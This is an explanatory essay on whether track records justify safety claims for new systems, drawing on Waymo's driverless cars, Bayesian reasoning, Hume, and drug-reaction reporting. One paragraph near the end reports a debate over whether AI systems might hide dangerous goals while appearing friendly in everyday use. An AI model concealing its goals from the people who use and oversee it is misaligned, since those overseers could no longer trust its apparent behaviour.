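# Whether experience with past technologies can justify confidence that new systems are safe

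## What does a safety claim say, and what could support it?

Before people rely on a new car, drug, reactor or computer program, they want to know whether it will hurt anyone. A common argument from experience is that earlier products of the same kind did little harm, or that this one has run for a while without trouble. Engineers, doctors, regulators and courts all reason like this, often because a new system has a short record and they have little else to go on. How much confidence this reasoning justifies depends partly on statistics and partly on how similar two systems must be for the record of one to be evidence about the other.

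In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, began running its sixth-generation "Driver" (the sensors, computers and software that replace the human) with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) described the new system as the product of "seven years of safety-proven service" and nearly 200 million driverless miles, but earlier generations drove those miles. The new one has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidars (laser range-finders) instead of five, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. It is also fitted to a different vehicle, from the Chinese carmaker Geely, according to eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* (2026), and Waymo intends it for places with harsher winters.

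Six months later, a hypothetical maker in Waymo's position might add that its new cars have not had a single accident. Waymo's real cars do crash, and the company publishes the rates. The hypothetical maker's case for safety would then be that its last system was safe and that the new one has been safe so far.

### Two inferences

That argument conflates the inference from a system's own past to its future with the inference from older systems to a new one. Either can fail while the other holds. The first fails if a software update changes the cars, if the cars meet new kinds of situations, or if six months was too short for a rare fault to appear. The second fails if whatever kept the old system safe is missing from its successor. For example, the old system's 29 cameras may have provided redundancy that the new system's 13 cannot. Waymo answers that the new cameras are much better and that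 lidar and radar back them up. That may well be right, but it is an argument from the design rather than from the record.

A safety claim about a new system can depend heavily on how well experience with older systems applies to it. When Waymo (2024) unveiled the sixth generation of its driving system, it wrote that knowledge from its whole fleet, including earlier hardware, "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" the models that drive the cars. The new sensors had by then covered thousands of miles on real roads and millions in simulation. Waymo therefore used the older record as a reason to collect less new evidence. If that record applies less well to the new system than Waymo supposed, the validation was weaker than it appeared.

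### What "safe" leaves out

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, used in a given way, will cause a given harm no more often than a stated rate. Anyone who makes one should also say how confident they are. Someone who says only "The new taxi is safe" has roughly identified the system, but not the use, the harm, the rate or their confidence.

The conditions a safety claim covers matter, as Waymo's 2026 record shows. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November, California banned the cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that they kept driving into closed lanes and construction zones. The ban doesn't contradict the 95%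 figure, because the human benchmark behind that figure covers surface streets but not freeways.

A safety claim depends as much on which harm it counts as on which roads it covers. The recall documents that Rivers summarizes list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collision or injury in any of them. These incidents add nothing to a count of collisions, but they add eleven in under six weeks to a count of cars in places where road crews may be standing. California's motor-vehicle department took the second view and called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

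A system's operating conditions are its environment, users and tasks, and how often each situation comes up. (Engineers of driverless cars call the roads, weather and other conditions for which they built and tested a car its "operational design domain".) *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in spring 2026 because the software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The fault came to light in severe weather in San Antonio. About nine-tenths of the miles on Waymo's safety page come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars presumably encountered few flooded highways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say that the cars in the data travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

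It is easy to overlook that how often a system causes harm depends on where it is used. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles on both streets and freeways, while a driverless car has 0.05 on streets and 2 on freeways. If a tenth of the car's miles are on freeways, its average is about 0.25, four times better than the humans. If the company expands and half the car's miles are on freeways, the average rises to just over 1, slightly worse than the humans, even though the car hasn't changed. The campaign group Families for Safe Streets has a rule that would catch this problem. It says in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that driverless cars should be at least ten times safer than people on average and never worse than people in any single domain where they operate. The factor of ten is debatable, but the rule is right to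 tie the crash rate to the conditions.

Two safety records can also show the same accident rate but justify different levels of confidence. Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate in both cities. At the human rate, we would expect about ten such crashes over the Los Angeles miles but only about two over the Atlanta miles. The Atlanta result could therefore more easily be luck, and we can calculate how much more easily using the arithmetic of accident-free records.

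With the blanks filled in, the vague claim might become this:

> We are 95% confident that, over the next year, sixth-generation Waymo cars without a human driver will have at most one crash that seriously injures or kills someone for every 20 million miles they drive. This claim covers driving on the surface streets of Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, in roughly the traffic and weather that Waymo's cars have driven in there so far.

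The figures are made up (once per 20 million miles is about a quarter of the human benchmark rate). The claim may be too strong or too weak, but it is specific enough to challenge. A critic can ask how many of the past miles were driven with the new hardware, or wait a year and compare the actual rate with the claimed one.

The rate in such a claim is the probability that the system fails dangerously on one use, or in one mile or hour of operation. Nobody observes this failure probability directly. Waymo's published percentages work out to about three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 90 million miles. A car with a somewhat higher or lower failure probability could easily have had the same number of crashes, so the company puts 95% confidence intervals around its rates.

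Estimating a rate for a new case from past cases also requires choosing a reference class, the group of past cases from which to take the rate, and this choice can change the rate a lot. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so "safer than a human driver" is a nearly four times stricter standard in Phoenix. For the sixth-generation car, the possible reference classes include Waymo's earlier cars, the first year of each earlier generation, and all driverless cars from any company. Waymo publishes its rates under the single name "Waymo Driver". It had already counted nearly 200 million miles when the sixth generation started work, so most of the 271 million must come from older hardware. Anyone who applies the 95% to the new car has therefore chosen a reference class, perhaps without noticing.

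### What could support the claim

The obvious support for a safety claim is the system's own track record, which includes what people have observed in real use, how much the system was used, and how they looked for failures. How they looked matters because an unreported accident and no accident look the same in the record. Waymo has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while the federal road-safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore adjusts its human benchmark for injuries of any severity to account for underreporting, but does not adjust its benchmark for serious injuries.

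Predecessors' records also support a safety claim, to the extent that they transfer to the new system. Tests let the assessor choose the situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Analysis of the design is another source of support. For instance, a fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Expert judgment tends to fill the remaining gaps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence in much the same way and adds comparison with a baseline, such as how well humans do the same job. People disagree about what counts as evidence, in particular whether a credible report of what happened counts or only a scientific study does.

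A safety case combines these supports. The usual definition is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The top claim ("the system is safe for this use") rests on narrower claims ("the braking system meets its specification"), which rest on evidence. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which covers the wider family of assurance cases, gives test results, reviews and simulations as examples of such evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965. A system's owners should keep its safety case up to date until they retire the system. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, list car-making, rail signalling, nuclear power, defense, and oil and gas among the industries whose standards or regulations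 require one. Waymo also has a safety case, which it uses to judge readiness to drive. It treats its public crash figures as a check after the fact.

In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) distinguish doubt about whether evidence is trustworthy from doubt about whether it is appropriate to the claim. In their simplest case, confidence in the claim is *p* × *g*, where *g* is confidence in the evidence itself and *p* is confidence in the inference from the evidence to the claim. Waymo's older record might deserve a *g* near 1, since federal rules require the crash reports. But if a reader gives the inference from old hardware to new a *p* of 0.5, confidence in the claim cannot exceed 0.5, however many more miles the old cars drive.

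When two pieces of evidence support a claim independently, the model gives the claim more confidence than either piece would alone. If the inferences are sound and an assessor has confidence of 0.5 in the tests and 0.75 in a formal verification (a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification), confidence in the claim is 0.875. The same calculation would give too high a figure for the maker's two reasons, the old system's record and the new system's six months, because both depend on the same company's reporting, and probably on much of the same software and many of the same streets.

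Such numbers deserve some suspicion anyway. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on real assurance cases. The interviewees distrusted numerical scores and preferred peer review, checklists and deliberately looking for objections. Diemert and colleagues also describe how two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce the worked examples behind several scoring methods. These attempts mostly failed or gave implausible results.

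### Bayes' rule with a hundred systems

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs based on evidence, is a more careful way to treat the maker's two reasons. Suppose experience with earlier systems suggests that 80 of 100 new systems meet the safety claim and 20 do not. Suppose also that 76 of those 80 would get through six months without an accident, as would 10 of the other 20.

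| | Meets the claim | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident in six months | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| At least one accident | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The prior probability that a given system meets the claim, before the six months, is 80%. If the system has no accident in that time, it is one of the 86 in the top row, of which 76 meet the claim, so the posterior probability is 76/86, or about 88%. If it has an accident, the posterior probability is 4/14, or about 29%. In this example, a clean record raises confidence by about 8 percentage points, and an accident lowers it by about 51.

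The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here a clean record has a probability of 95% for good systems and 50% for bad ones, so the ratio is 1.9. Multiplying the prior odds (80 to 20, or 4 to 1) by 1.9 gives 7.6 to 1, which is the same 88%.

If the systems saw so little use that 18 of the 20 bad ones would also have come through clean, the posterior is 76/94, about 81%, and we have learned almost nothing from the six months. If instead the predecessors were a poor guide and only 40 of the 100 systems meet the claim, the same clean record (38 good systems and 30 bad ones) leaves the probability at 56%. Experience with the predecessors is used to set the prior, and the new system's own record determines the likelihood ratio, so a maker who cites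 both has to defend both numbers.

### Hume's problem

The calculation depends on the assumption that the seventh month will be like the first six. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked why experience should be "extended to future times, and to other objects", which are the maker's two steps. He argued that logic alone cannot justify them, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot justify them either, because any argument from experience already relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which makes the justification circular. Hume thought that people make the inference out of habit rather than reason, but he did not conclude that they should stop learning from experience. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* surveys later replies. Some philosophers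 hold that pure reasoning can show a prediction to be probable even if it cannot show it to be certain, while a significant number accept that the problem has no solution.

The problem of induction is too general to help someone decide whether to get into the taxi. It casts equal doubt on expecting the car to arrive, expecting it to crash, and expecting bread to be nourishing. Yet people do distinguish better inferences from worse ones, as Hume noticed. He wrote that eggs look as alike as anything, but nobody expects them all to taste the same, and that people feel sure only after a long run of uniform trials. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls the question of what separates good inductions from bad ones the "characterization problem". It expresses doubt that the question has a rewarding general answer, but describes interesting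 partial ones.

An assessor needs partial answers, such as which differences between Waymo's fifth and sixth generations affect a particular failure, and engineers can check these. Waymo recalled both generations over problems with closed freeway lanes and flooded roads, so it treated the old and new cars as alike in at least those two respects.

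## Do credible reports count as evidence, or only scientific studies?

Bayes' rule applies to any observation, whether or not a researcher made it. Suppose a passenger says that one of a company's new taxis drove straight at a cyclist and swerved at the last moment. She wasn't running a study, nobody can repeat what she saw, and she may have misjudged the distance. Someone who accepts only scientific studies would ignore her report, while someone who accepts any credible report would lower their confidence in the car at least a little. Outsiders often know little about a new system beyond reports like hers, so accepting only studies can leave them with no evidence.

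### The broad view

On the broad view, an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio above 1). In *Rational Evidence*, Yudkowsky, Nesov and Pace give the example of a writer who tells you he is wearing white socks. This is some evidence that he is, because he is more likely to say so if it's true. But you can't check it by experiment, so it isn't scientific knowledge. In court, you could testify that he told you so, but not that the socks were white.

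Yudkowsky (2007), in *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence*, imagines that a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence who runs organized crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the man, yet no court would jail him on the commissioner's word. Both reactions can be right. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that commissioners would name half of all real crime bosses but only one in a million other people, a likelihood ratio of 500,000 to 1. In a city of 500,000 people with one crime boss, the commissioner's word then brings the odds that the man is the boss to about even, which is enough reason to avoid insulting him but far too little to imprison him.

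Yudkowsky explains the courts' refusal by what would happen if they jailed everyone a commissioner named. They would catch many crime bosses at first, but over time the power would corrupt the commissioners, the real bosses would hide better, and more of the prisoners would be innocent. Relying on a kind of evidence can therefore lower its likelihood ratio. Safety records have the same weakness, because makers have a reason to report fewer accidents once a regulator bases approval on those reports.

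The law itself starts from something close to the broad view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, one influential account treats evidence as relevant if its likelihood ratio is anything other than 1. If the blood at a crime scene is type A, the accused has type A blood, and so does half of the suspect population, the ratio is 2 to 1 in favor of guilt. If only a quarter of the population has that type, the ratio is 4 to 1. (Some legal scholars object that courts also admit facts that fit both sides' stories equally well, such as a drive to the town where the murder happened.)

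Courts then exclude some of this relevant evidence. The best-known example is hearsay, where a witness repeats what someone else said to prove that it was true. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen defended the exclusion because he thought hearsay tempts lazy judges and invites fraud, but he admitted that a policeman who ignored it while investigating would be negligent. Another defense is that lawyers who can't use second-hand evidence have to find first-hand evidence. This is also a good argument for strictness about safety claims, because a maker who can't rely on testimonials may have to run a proper study. Jeremy Bentham thought that courts should admit nearly everything relevant. Frederick Schauer replies that a fixed rule may produce fewer mistakes than fallible people judging case by case, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critics who see little empirical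 support for this.

Scientific evidence is narrower for a different reason. Yudkowsky defines science as the knowledge that anyone can reproduce for themselves, which excludes history. We have good reason to believe that Alexander the Great existed, but we have to take the word of Plutarch and others. By this definition, a track record is also history, because outsiders can't reproduce Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. Researchers can use those miles to support a generalization about driverless cars, but they still have to trust whoever kept the record.

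These restrictions can delay recognition of a real danger. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that Svante Arrhenius first estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet in 1896, roughly eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. A reader with good judgment could have believed him much sooner. The post still defends strict norms for public decisions, because people who disagree about prior probabilities can still agree on findings with very large likelihood ratios. It also predicts that looser norms would lead to vaccine bans more often than to sensible regulation.

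### Trusting a witness

If testimony counts as evidence, we still need to know how much to trust it. In *Of Miracles*, from the same 1748 book as his doubts about induction, Hume argued that we believe witnesses only because we have usually found their reports to match the facts. We should therefore believe them less when they contradict each other, are few, or have an interest in what they say. He also approved of an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The prince was wrong because he used his experience of one climate to reject reports from another.

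The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that they become more careful after meeting liars. His best argument was that if trust came from experience, as Hume held, small children would be the most skeptical people, but they are the most trusting. C. A. J. Coady also objected to Hume in *Testimony* (1992), arguing that hardly anyone has personally checked enough reports to establish that witnesses are reliable, and that most of what we call common experience comes from other people's testimony.

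Reid and Coady seem right that we can't begin by trusting nobody. But our default trust can be overridden, and safety claims often come from people with a strong reason to mislead. We can account for this with the likelihood ratio. If a carmaker would call its car safe whether or not it was, the statement has a ratio of 1 and we learn nothing from it. If one of its engineers says that the brakes are faulty and loses her job over it, the ratio could be large, because few people would give up their job to make a false report. A credible report therefore needs a source who is in a position to know and has no strong reason to mislead, and the carmaker meets only the first condition.

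### The case for counting only studies

Medicine has the best-developed version of the strict view. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, describes medicine's hierarchy of evidence for treatments. Reviews that pool several randomized trials, in which researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, rank highest. Single randomized trials rank next, followed by reviews of observational studies, single observational studies, physiological studies and, last, doctors' unsystematic observations.

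Anecdotes rank lowest as evidence partly because of how cases get selected. Doctors and patients report what strikes them, and nobody counts the rest. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir*, a study of European drug-reaction reports, warns that the number of people who took a drug is often unknown, which makes it hard to calculate a rate from the reports. Selection can also make something look safer than it is. For example, we can hear from a man who has ridden without a helmet for forty years, but not from riders who were killed doing the same.

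Memory also makes reports less reliable. Someone who falls ill tries much harder to recall possible causes than someone who stays well. Similarly, the passenger in the taxi might remember the cyclist as closer after reading about a crash.

The lack of a comparison group is probably the worst of these problems. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered anyway, and one who gets worse might have done so without it. *Statins combined with niacin reduce the risk of peripheral neuropathy* notes that the patient's illness, another drug or something else may explain an event reported to MedWatch, the reporting program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

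Even careful observers can go wrong without a fair comparison. Wong and colleagues describe how a useless screening test can seem to prolong life. Suppose two people get the same cancer at the same time and both die at 70. A scan finds one person's cancer at 62, and symptoms reveal the other's at 67. Counted from diagnosis, the first survived for eight years and the second for three, although the scan didn't prolong the first person's life. A doctor who saw hundreds of such patients would sincerely report that screening works.

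### Parachutes

In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke review in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They searched for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. Their point was that people can know something works without a randomized trial.

However, parachutes do have a comparison group, because people have fallen from great heights without them. Nearly all of those people died, while nearly everyone with a working parachute lives. Selection and faulty memory can't explain an effect that large and quick. Few medical treatments are like this. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes et al., 2018) examined 35 practices that medical authors had likened to parachutes. Researchers had run randomized trials of 22 of them, and only 6 of the 22 showed a clear benefit.

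Another satirical paper exposed a weakness of trials. Yeh and colleagues (2018) ran a randomized trial in which 23 volunteers jumped from a parked aircraft wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was about 0.6 meters, and nobody in either group was hurt. The trial's design ranks highest in the evidence hierarchy for single studies, but it didn't test parachutes under the conditions they are used in, so an anecdote about one real fall would tell you more.

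Unlike the claim that parachutes save lives, safety claims about mature technology usually concern small rates and involve comparison with an alternative that is also fairly safe. A traveler who has survived a thousand taxi rides can't tell whether her taxis crash once per million miles or once per ten million, because her experience would be almost the same in both cases.

### A dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum

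The two standards came into conflict in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited money. The post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* criticized people who expect human-level AI soon, and fear it, for offering stories, home-made models, and results about one thing presented as results about another. It compared the models to forecasts in Finnish local politics, where supporters and opponents of a railway each produce one that favors their side. The post defined evidence as high-quality studies that other studies corroborate. These studies didn't have to pass peer review before publication, but they did have to survive scrutiny and replication afterwards.

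A commenter replied that measurements of AI progress are evidence, even if weak. The commenter thought that advocates often overstate such results, but distinguished a weak argument from an unsupported one. The commenter added that peer-reviewed science has problems too, citing influential Alzheimer's research with doctored images and psychological findings that looked much weaker after other researchers tried to repeat them.

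The poster answered that decision-makers must set some minimum standard for evidence, because people can find "evidence" for anything. A creationist could call the complexity of life limited evidence for a designer, add that the stakes are enormous, and demand action.

Much of this dispute is about the word "evidence". The poster accepted that some rigorous studies provide "some meager evidence", and the commenter accepted that we should heavily discount uncertain estimates. If one had said "proof good enough to act on" and the other "anything that should change your mind a little" instead of "evidence", many of the replies would have been unnecessary.

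An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Complex life doesn't pass this test as evidence for creationism, because evolution also leads us to expect it, so the creationist example doesn't show that the broad view needs a minimum standard. But the example does point to the danger that a determined advocate can collect ten supporting anecdotes for almost any claim, true or false. The fact that he found ten therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if each anecdote would have been informative had we come across it by chance. Anyone weighing weak evidence has to ask how it was collected. A rule that ignores all weak evidence does have the advantage of being hard for advocates to exploit.

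The underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if nobody has good evidence. The poster said that sticking with the status quo is often best, since charities can spend the same money on projects with proven benefits. The commenter replied that doing nothing is also a decision, and that only formal settings such as courts have a fixed burden. In the commenter's view, everyone else should choose the option with the best expected result, even if it is less certain, just as an investment that returns between 0% and 10% can be better than one that reliably returns 1% or 2%. A third participant objected that the most attractive uncertain option is often the one people have overestimated the most, so its estimated value should be reduced substantially. The commenter agreed but said the uncertain option may still be better after that reduction.

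The commenter has the stronger argument about evidence, but the poster is right that some decisions need a threshold. The poster already used more than one, treating preliminary studies as enough to justify funding more research but not other spending. The threshold seems to depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so the commissioner's word can justify being polite to someone but not sending them to prison.

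In the forum dispute, the strict standard counted against a claim of danger. Applied to a new taxi, it would count equally against the claim that the taxi is safe, since six months of clean driving isn't a replicated study either. "There is no scientific evidence that it is harmful" and "there is no scientific evidence that it is safe" can both be true of the same product. Anyone who uses only the first sentence has quietly put the burden of proof on the critics. (When officials should act on limited evidence is a separate problem of policy.)

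### How reports of harm have held up

G. R. Venning (1982) checked the accuracy of first reports of suspected drug reactions that leading medical journals had published in 1963. He judged 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports, about three-quarters, to be clearly correct, which is an impressive share for the kind of evidence ranked lowest in the hierarchy.

Later follow-ups are less encouraging, mostly because few of the suspected reactions were checked. Loke and colleagues (2006) followed 63 suspected reactions that journals had reported in 1997. They found no detailed follow-up for 52 of them, and controlled studies supported only three of the 63. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* did the same for 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs. Other articles had cited the original reports a median of seven times, but none had tested whether the suspicion was right.

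More than three of Loke's 63 reports may be true. An unchecked report is as credible as it was on the day it was published, and citing it seven times doesn't change that. The share of anecdotes that are correct could be as high as Venning's figure or much lower. Some are certainly false alarms. Wong and colleagues cite a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer that a prominent journal published and later studies did not confirm.

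Regulators and manufacturers act on anecdotal reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, examined products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Anecdotal reports were the supporting evidence in 72% of cases. This shows how heavily decision-makers relied on case reports, but not how often they were right to. In 1983, for instance, the maker of Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, stopped selling it after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

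The drug DES (diethylstilbestrol) shows how a few cases can reveal a harm that long experience had missed. From the 1940s, doctors gave this synthetic estrogen to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) compared eight patients with 32 other women, four for each patient, born at about the same time in the same hospitals. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the other women's mothers.

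The result was extremely unlikely to be luck, even with only eight patients. In seven of the groups of five, exactly one mother had taken the drug, and each time she was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be one in five for each group and (1/5)<sup>7</sup>, or about 1 in 78,000, for all seven. Late in 1971 the FDA warned doctors not to give DES to pregnant women.

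DES partly supports both sides of the dispute about evidence. A controlled trial in Chicago found in 1953 that the drug didn't prevent miscarriages, but many doctors kept prescribing it because their own experience with it seemed good. A stricter standard of evidence would have saved their patients. But the trial could not have found the cancer in patients' daughters, who were still babies. Doctors later noticed something odd, and a small study with a comparison group then linked the cancer to DES. According to Wong and colleagues, case reports were also an early signal of the bone-marrow failure that the antibiotic chloramphenicol can cause and of lung cancer from asbestos.

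### Why one report of harm outweighs many of safety

Doctors had given DES to a great many women without seeing this harm, yet eight cases were enough to outweigh that experience. This is because harm is very unlikely if a safety claim is true, whereas the absence of harm is only slightly more likely than if the claim is false.

Suppose a drug's maker claims that it causes liver failure in at most one in a million users, and the rival view is that it does so in one in 50,000. A particular user is 20 times more likely to get liver failure from the drug on the rival view, so one such case gives a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against the maker's claim. The probability that a user is unharmed is 0.999999 on the maker's view and 0.99998 on the rival view, a ratio of about 1.00002 in the claim's favor. It therefore takes roughly 158,000 unharmed users to offset one harmed user.

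That calculation assumes someone checks on every user. In practice, fewer than 10% of drug reactions may lead to a spontaneous report, according to *Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions and Their Description in Hospital Discharge Reports*, a study of one hospital's reports. The table shows what we could learn about the same drug after 100,000 people have taken it, if we started 80% confident in the claim.

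| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the drug is 20 times worse | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors report every case: at least one report | 9.5% | 86.5% | 9.1 against | 31% |
| Doctors report every case: no reports | 90.5% | 13.5% | 6.7 in favor | 96% |
| Doctors report one case in ten: at least one report | 1.0% | 18.1% | 18 against | 18% |
| Doctors report one case in ten: no reports | 99.0% | 81.9% | 1.2 in favor | 83% |

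If all harm is reported, the absence of reports is strong evidence that a system is safe. Reporting is usually patchy, though, and then the absence of reports raises confidence in safety by only three percentage points, while a report of harm lowers it by 62. The size of this asymmetry therefore depends on how complete the reporting is and is not fixed by logic. It is largest when we would probably have heard nothing even if the system were unsafe.

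A report has to be credible to have this effect. If there is also a 5% chance that some doctor blames the drug by mistake, the likelihood ratio of a report in the one-in-ten case falls from 18 to 3.7, and confidence drops to 52% instead of 18%. A report is therefore stronger evidence when the doctor rules out other causes, or when the patient gets ill again after restarting the drug.

Patchy reporting also makes it easier to calculate a minimum risk than a maximum. If 30 real and separate cases come from a million users, at least 30 in a million were harmed, and any unreported cases would raise the figure. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* derives both limits formally. Duplicate reports could push the minimum too high, though they typically make up less than 5% of the total. Calculating the maximum requires another assumption, in addition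 to assuming that the reports are real and separate.

Some harms also take so long to appear that an early lack of reported harm is not evidence of safety. The DES cancers typically appeared in the daughters' teens or early twenties. During the first ten years, mothers were equally likely to report being satisfied whether or not the drug caused these cancers, so even a thousand such reports had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.

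A single case is most damaging to a claim that something never happens. Wong and colleagues describe a rapid HIV test with a reported specificity of 100%, meaning that it never gives a positive result to an uninfected person. Among 15 women who had already had children, it gave one false positive. This showed that a positive result didn't prove infection in such women, though the sample was too small to estimate the error rate well. A claim that allows some harm is harder to refute. If cars had driven 200 million miles, one serious crash would hardly affect a claim that they have at most one per 20 million miles.

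People can agree on what has happened and still disagree about its likelihood ratio. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity. It treats this as direct evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory that such systems have alien and dangerous goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train the systems to seem friendly, so they would seem friendly whatever their goals were. In effect, they put the ratio near 1. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. This is a fair point about priors, since few coworkers mean harm, but it doesn't settle the ratio, which depends on how likely a dangerous system would be to give itself away in ordinary use.

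### When to trust an expert's experience

Often the report is a general judgment rather than an account of one event, such as "I've worked with these machines for twenty years, and this one is fine." Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuitive judgment. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

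Chess players meet both conditions, as do experienced nurses who sense that a newborn is getting an infection, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not. Feedback can differ even between doctors in the same hospital. Anesthesiologists find out within minutes if they made a mistake, while radiologists may never find out whether a diagnosis was correct. Kahneman and Klein also warn that how confident experts feel is a poor guide to whether they are right.

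Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He made the diagnosis by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Anyone who judged him by his track record alone would have trusted him.

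An expert's sense that a system is safe can be good evidence about frequent, visible faults but nearly worthless about rare ones. Someone who supervises test cars learns a lot about late braking, because it happens often and she sees the result at once. But Waymo's cars have about one serious-injury crash per 90 million miles. At 20,000 miles a year, she would cover only 600,000 miles in thirty years, so she would probably never see one.

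## How much does a record without accidents show?

Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles and about two in Atlanta. If crashes happen independently and we expect *m* of them, the probability of none is about e<sup>−*m*</sup>. Cars only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of no such crashes in Los Angeles and about a 1 in 7 chance in Atlanta.

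### The rule of three

We can also ask which failure probabilities a clean record rules out. A system that fails with probability *p* on each use has a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*np*</sup>, of getting through *n* uses without failing. This drops to 5% when *np* is 3, which is to say when we would have expected three failures. If the failure probability were above 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/*n* is a 95% confidence bound on the failure probability. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known among doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

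Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three (3/*n*) whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can only claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 6%. Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule for more than 30 cases because it is too pessimistic for shorter records. After ten operations without a death, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found that 3/(*n* + 1.7) comes within about 1% of the exact value even for records that short.

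Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of clean trials:

| Bound on the failure probability | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Each tenfold stricter claim takes ten times as many trials, and a single failure along the way spoils the count.

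The probability that a claim is true depends on a prior as well as the test results, so "95% confidence" in a claim does not mean that it has a 95% probability of being true. Suppose a tester runs 29 trials on each of 100 devices, all of which fail slightly more than one time in ten. About five of the devices will get through their trials without a failure by luck. For each of those five, the tester can report 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10%, and all five claims will be false.

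### Laplace's rule

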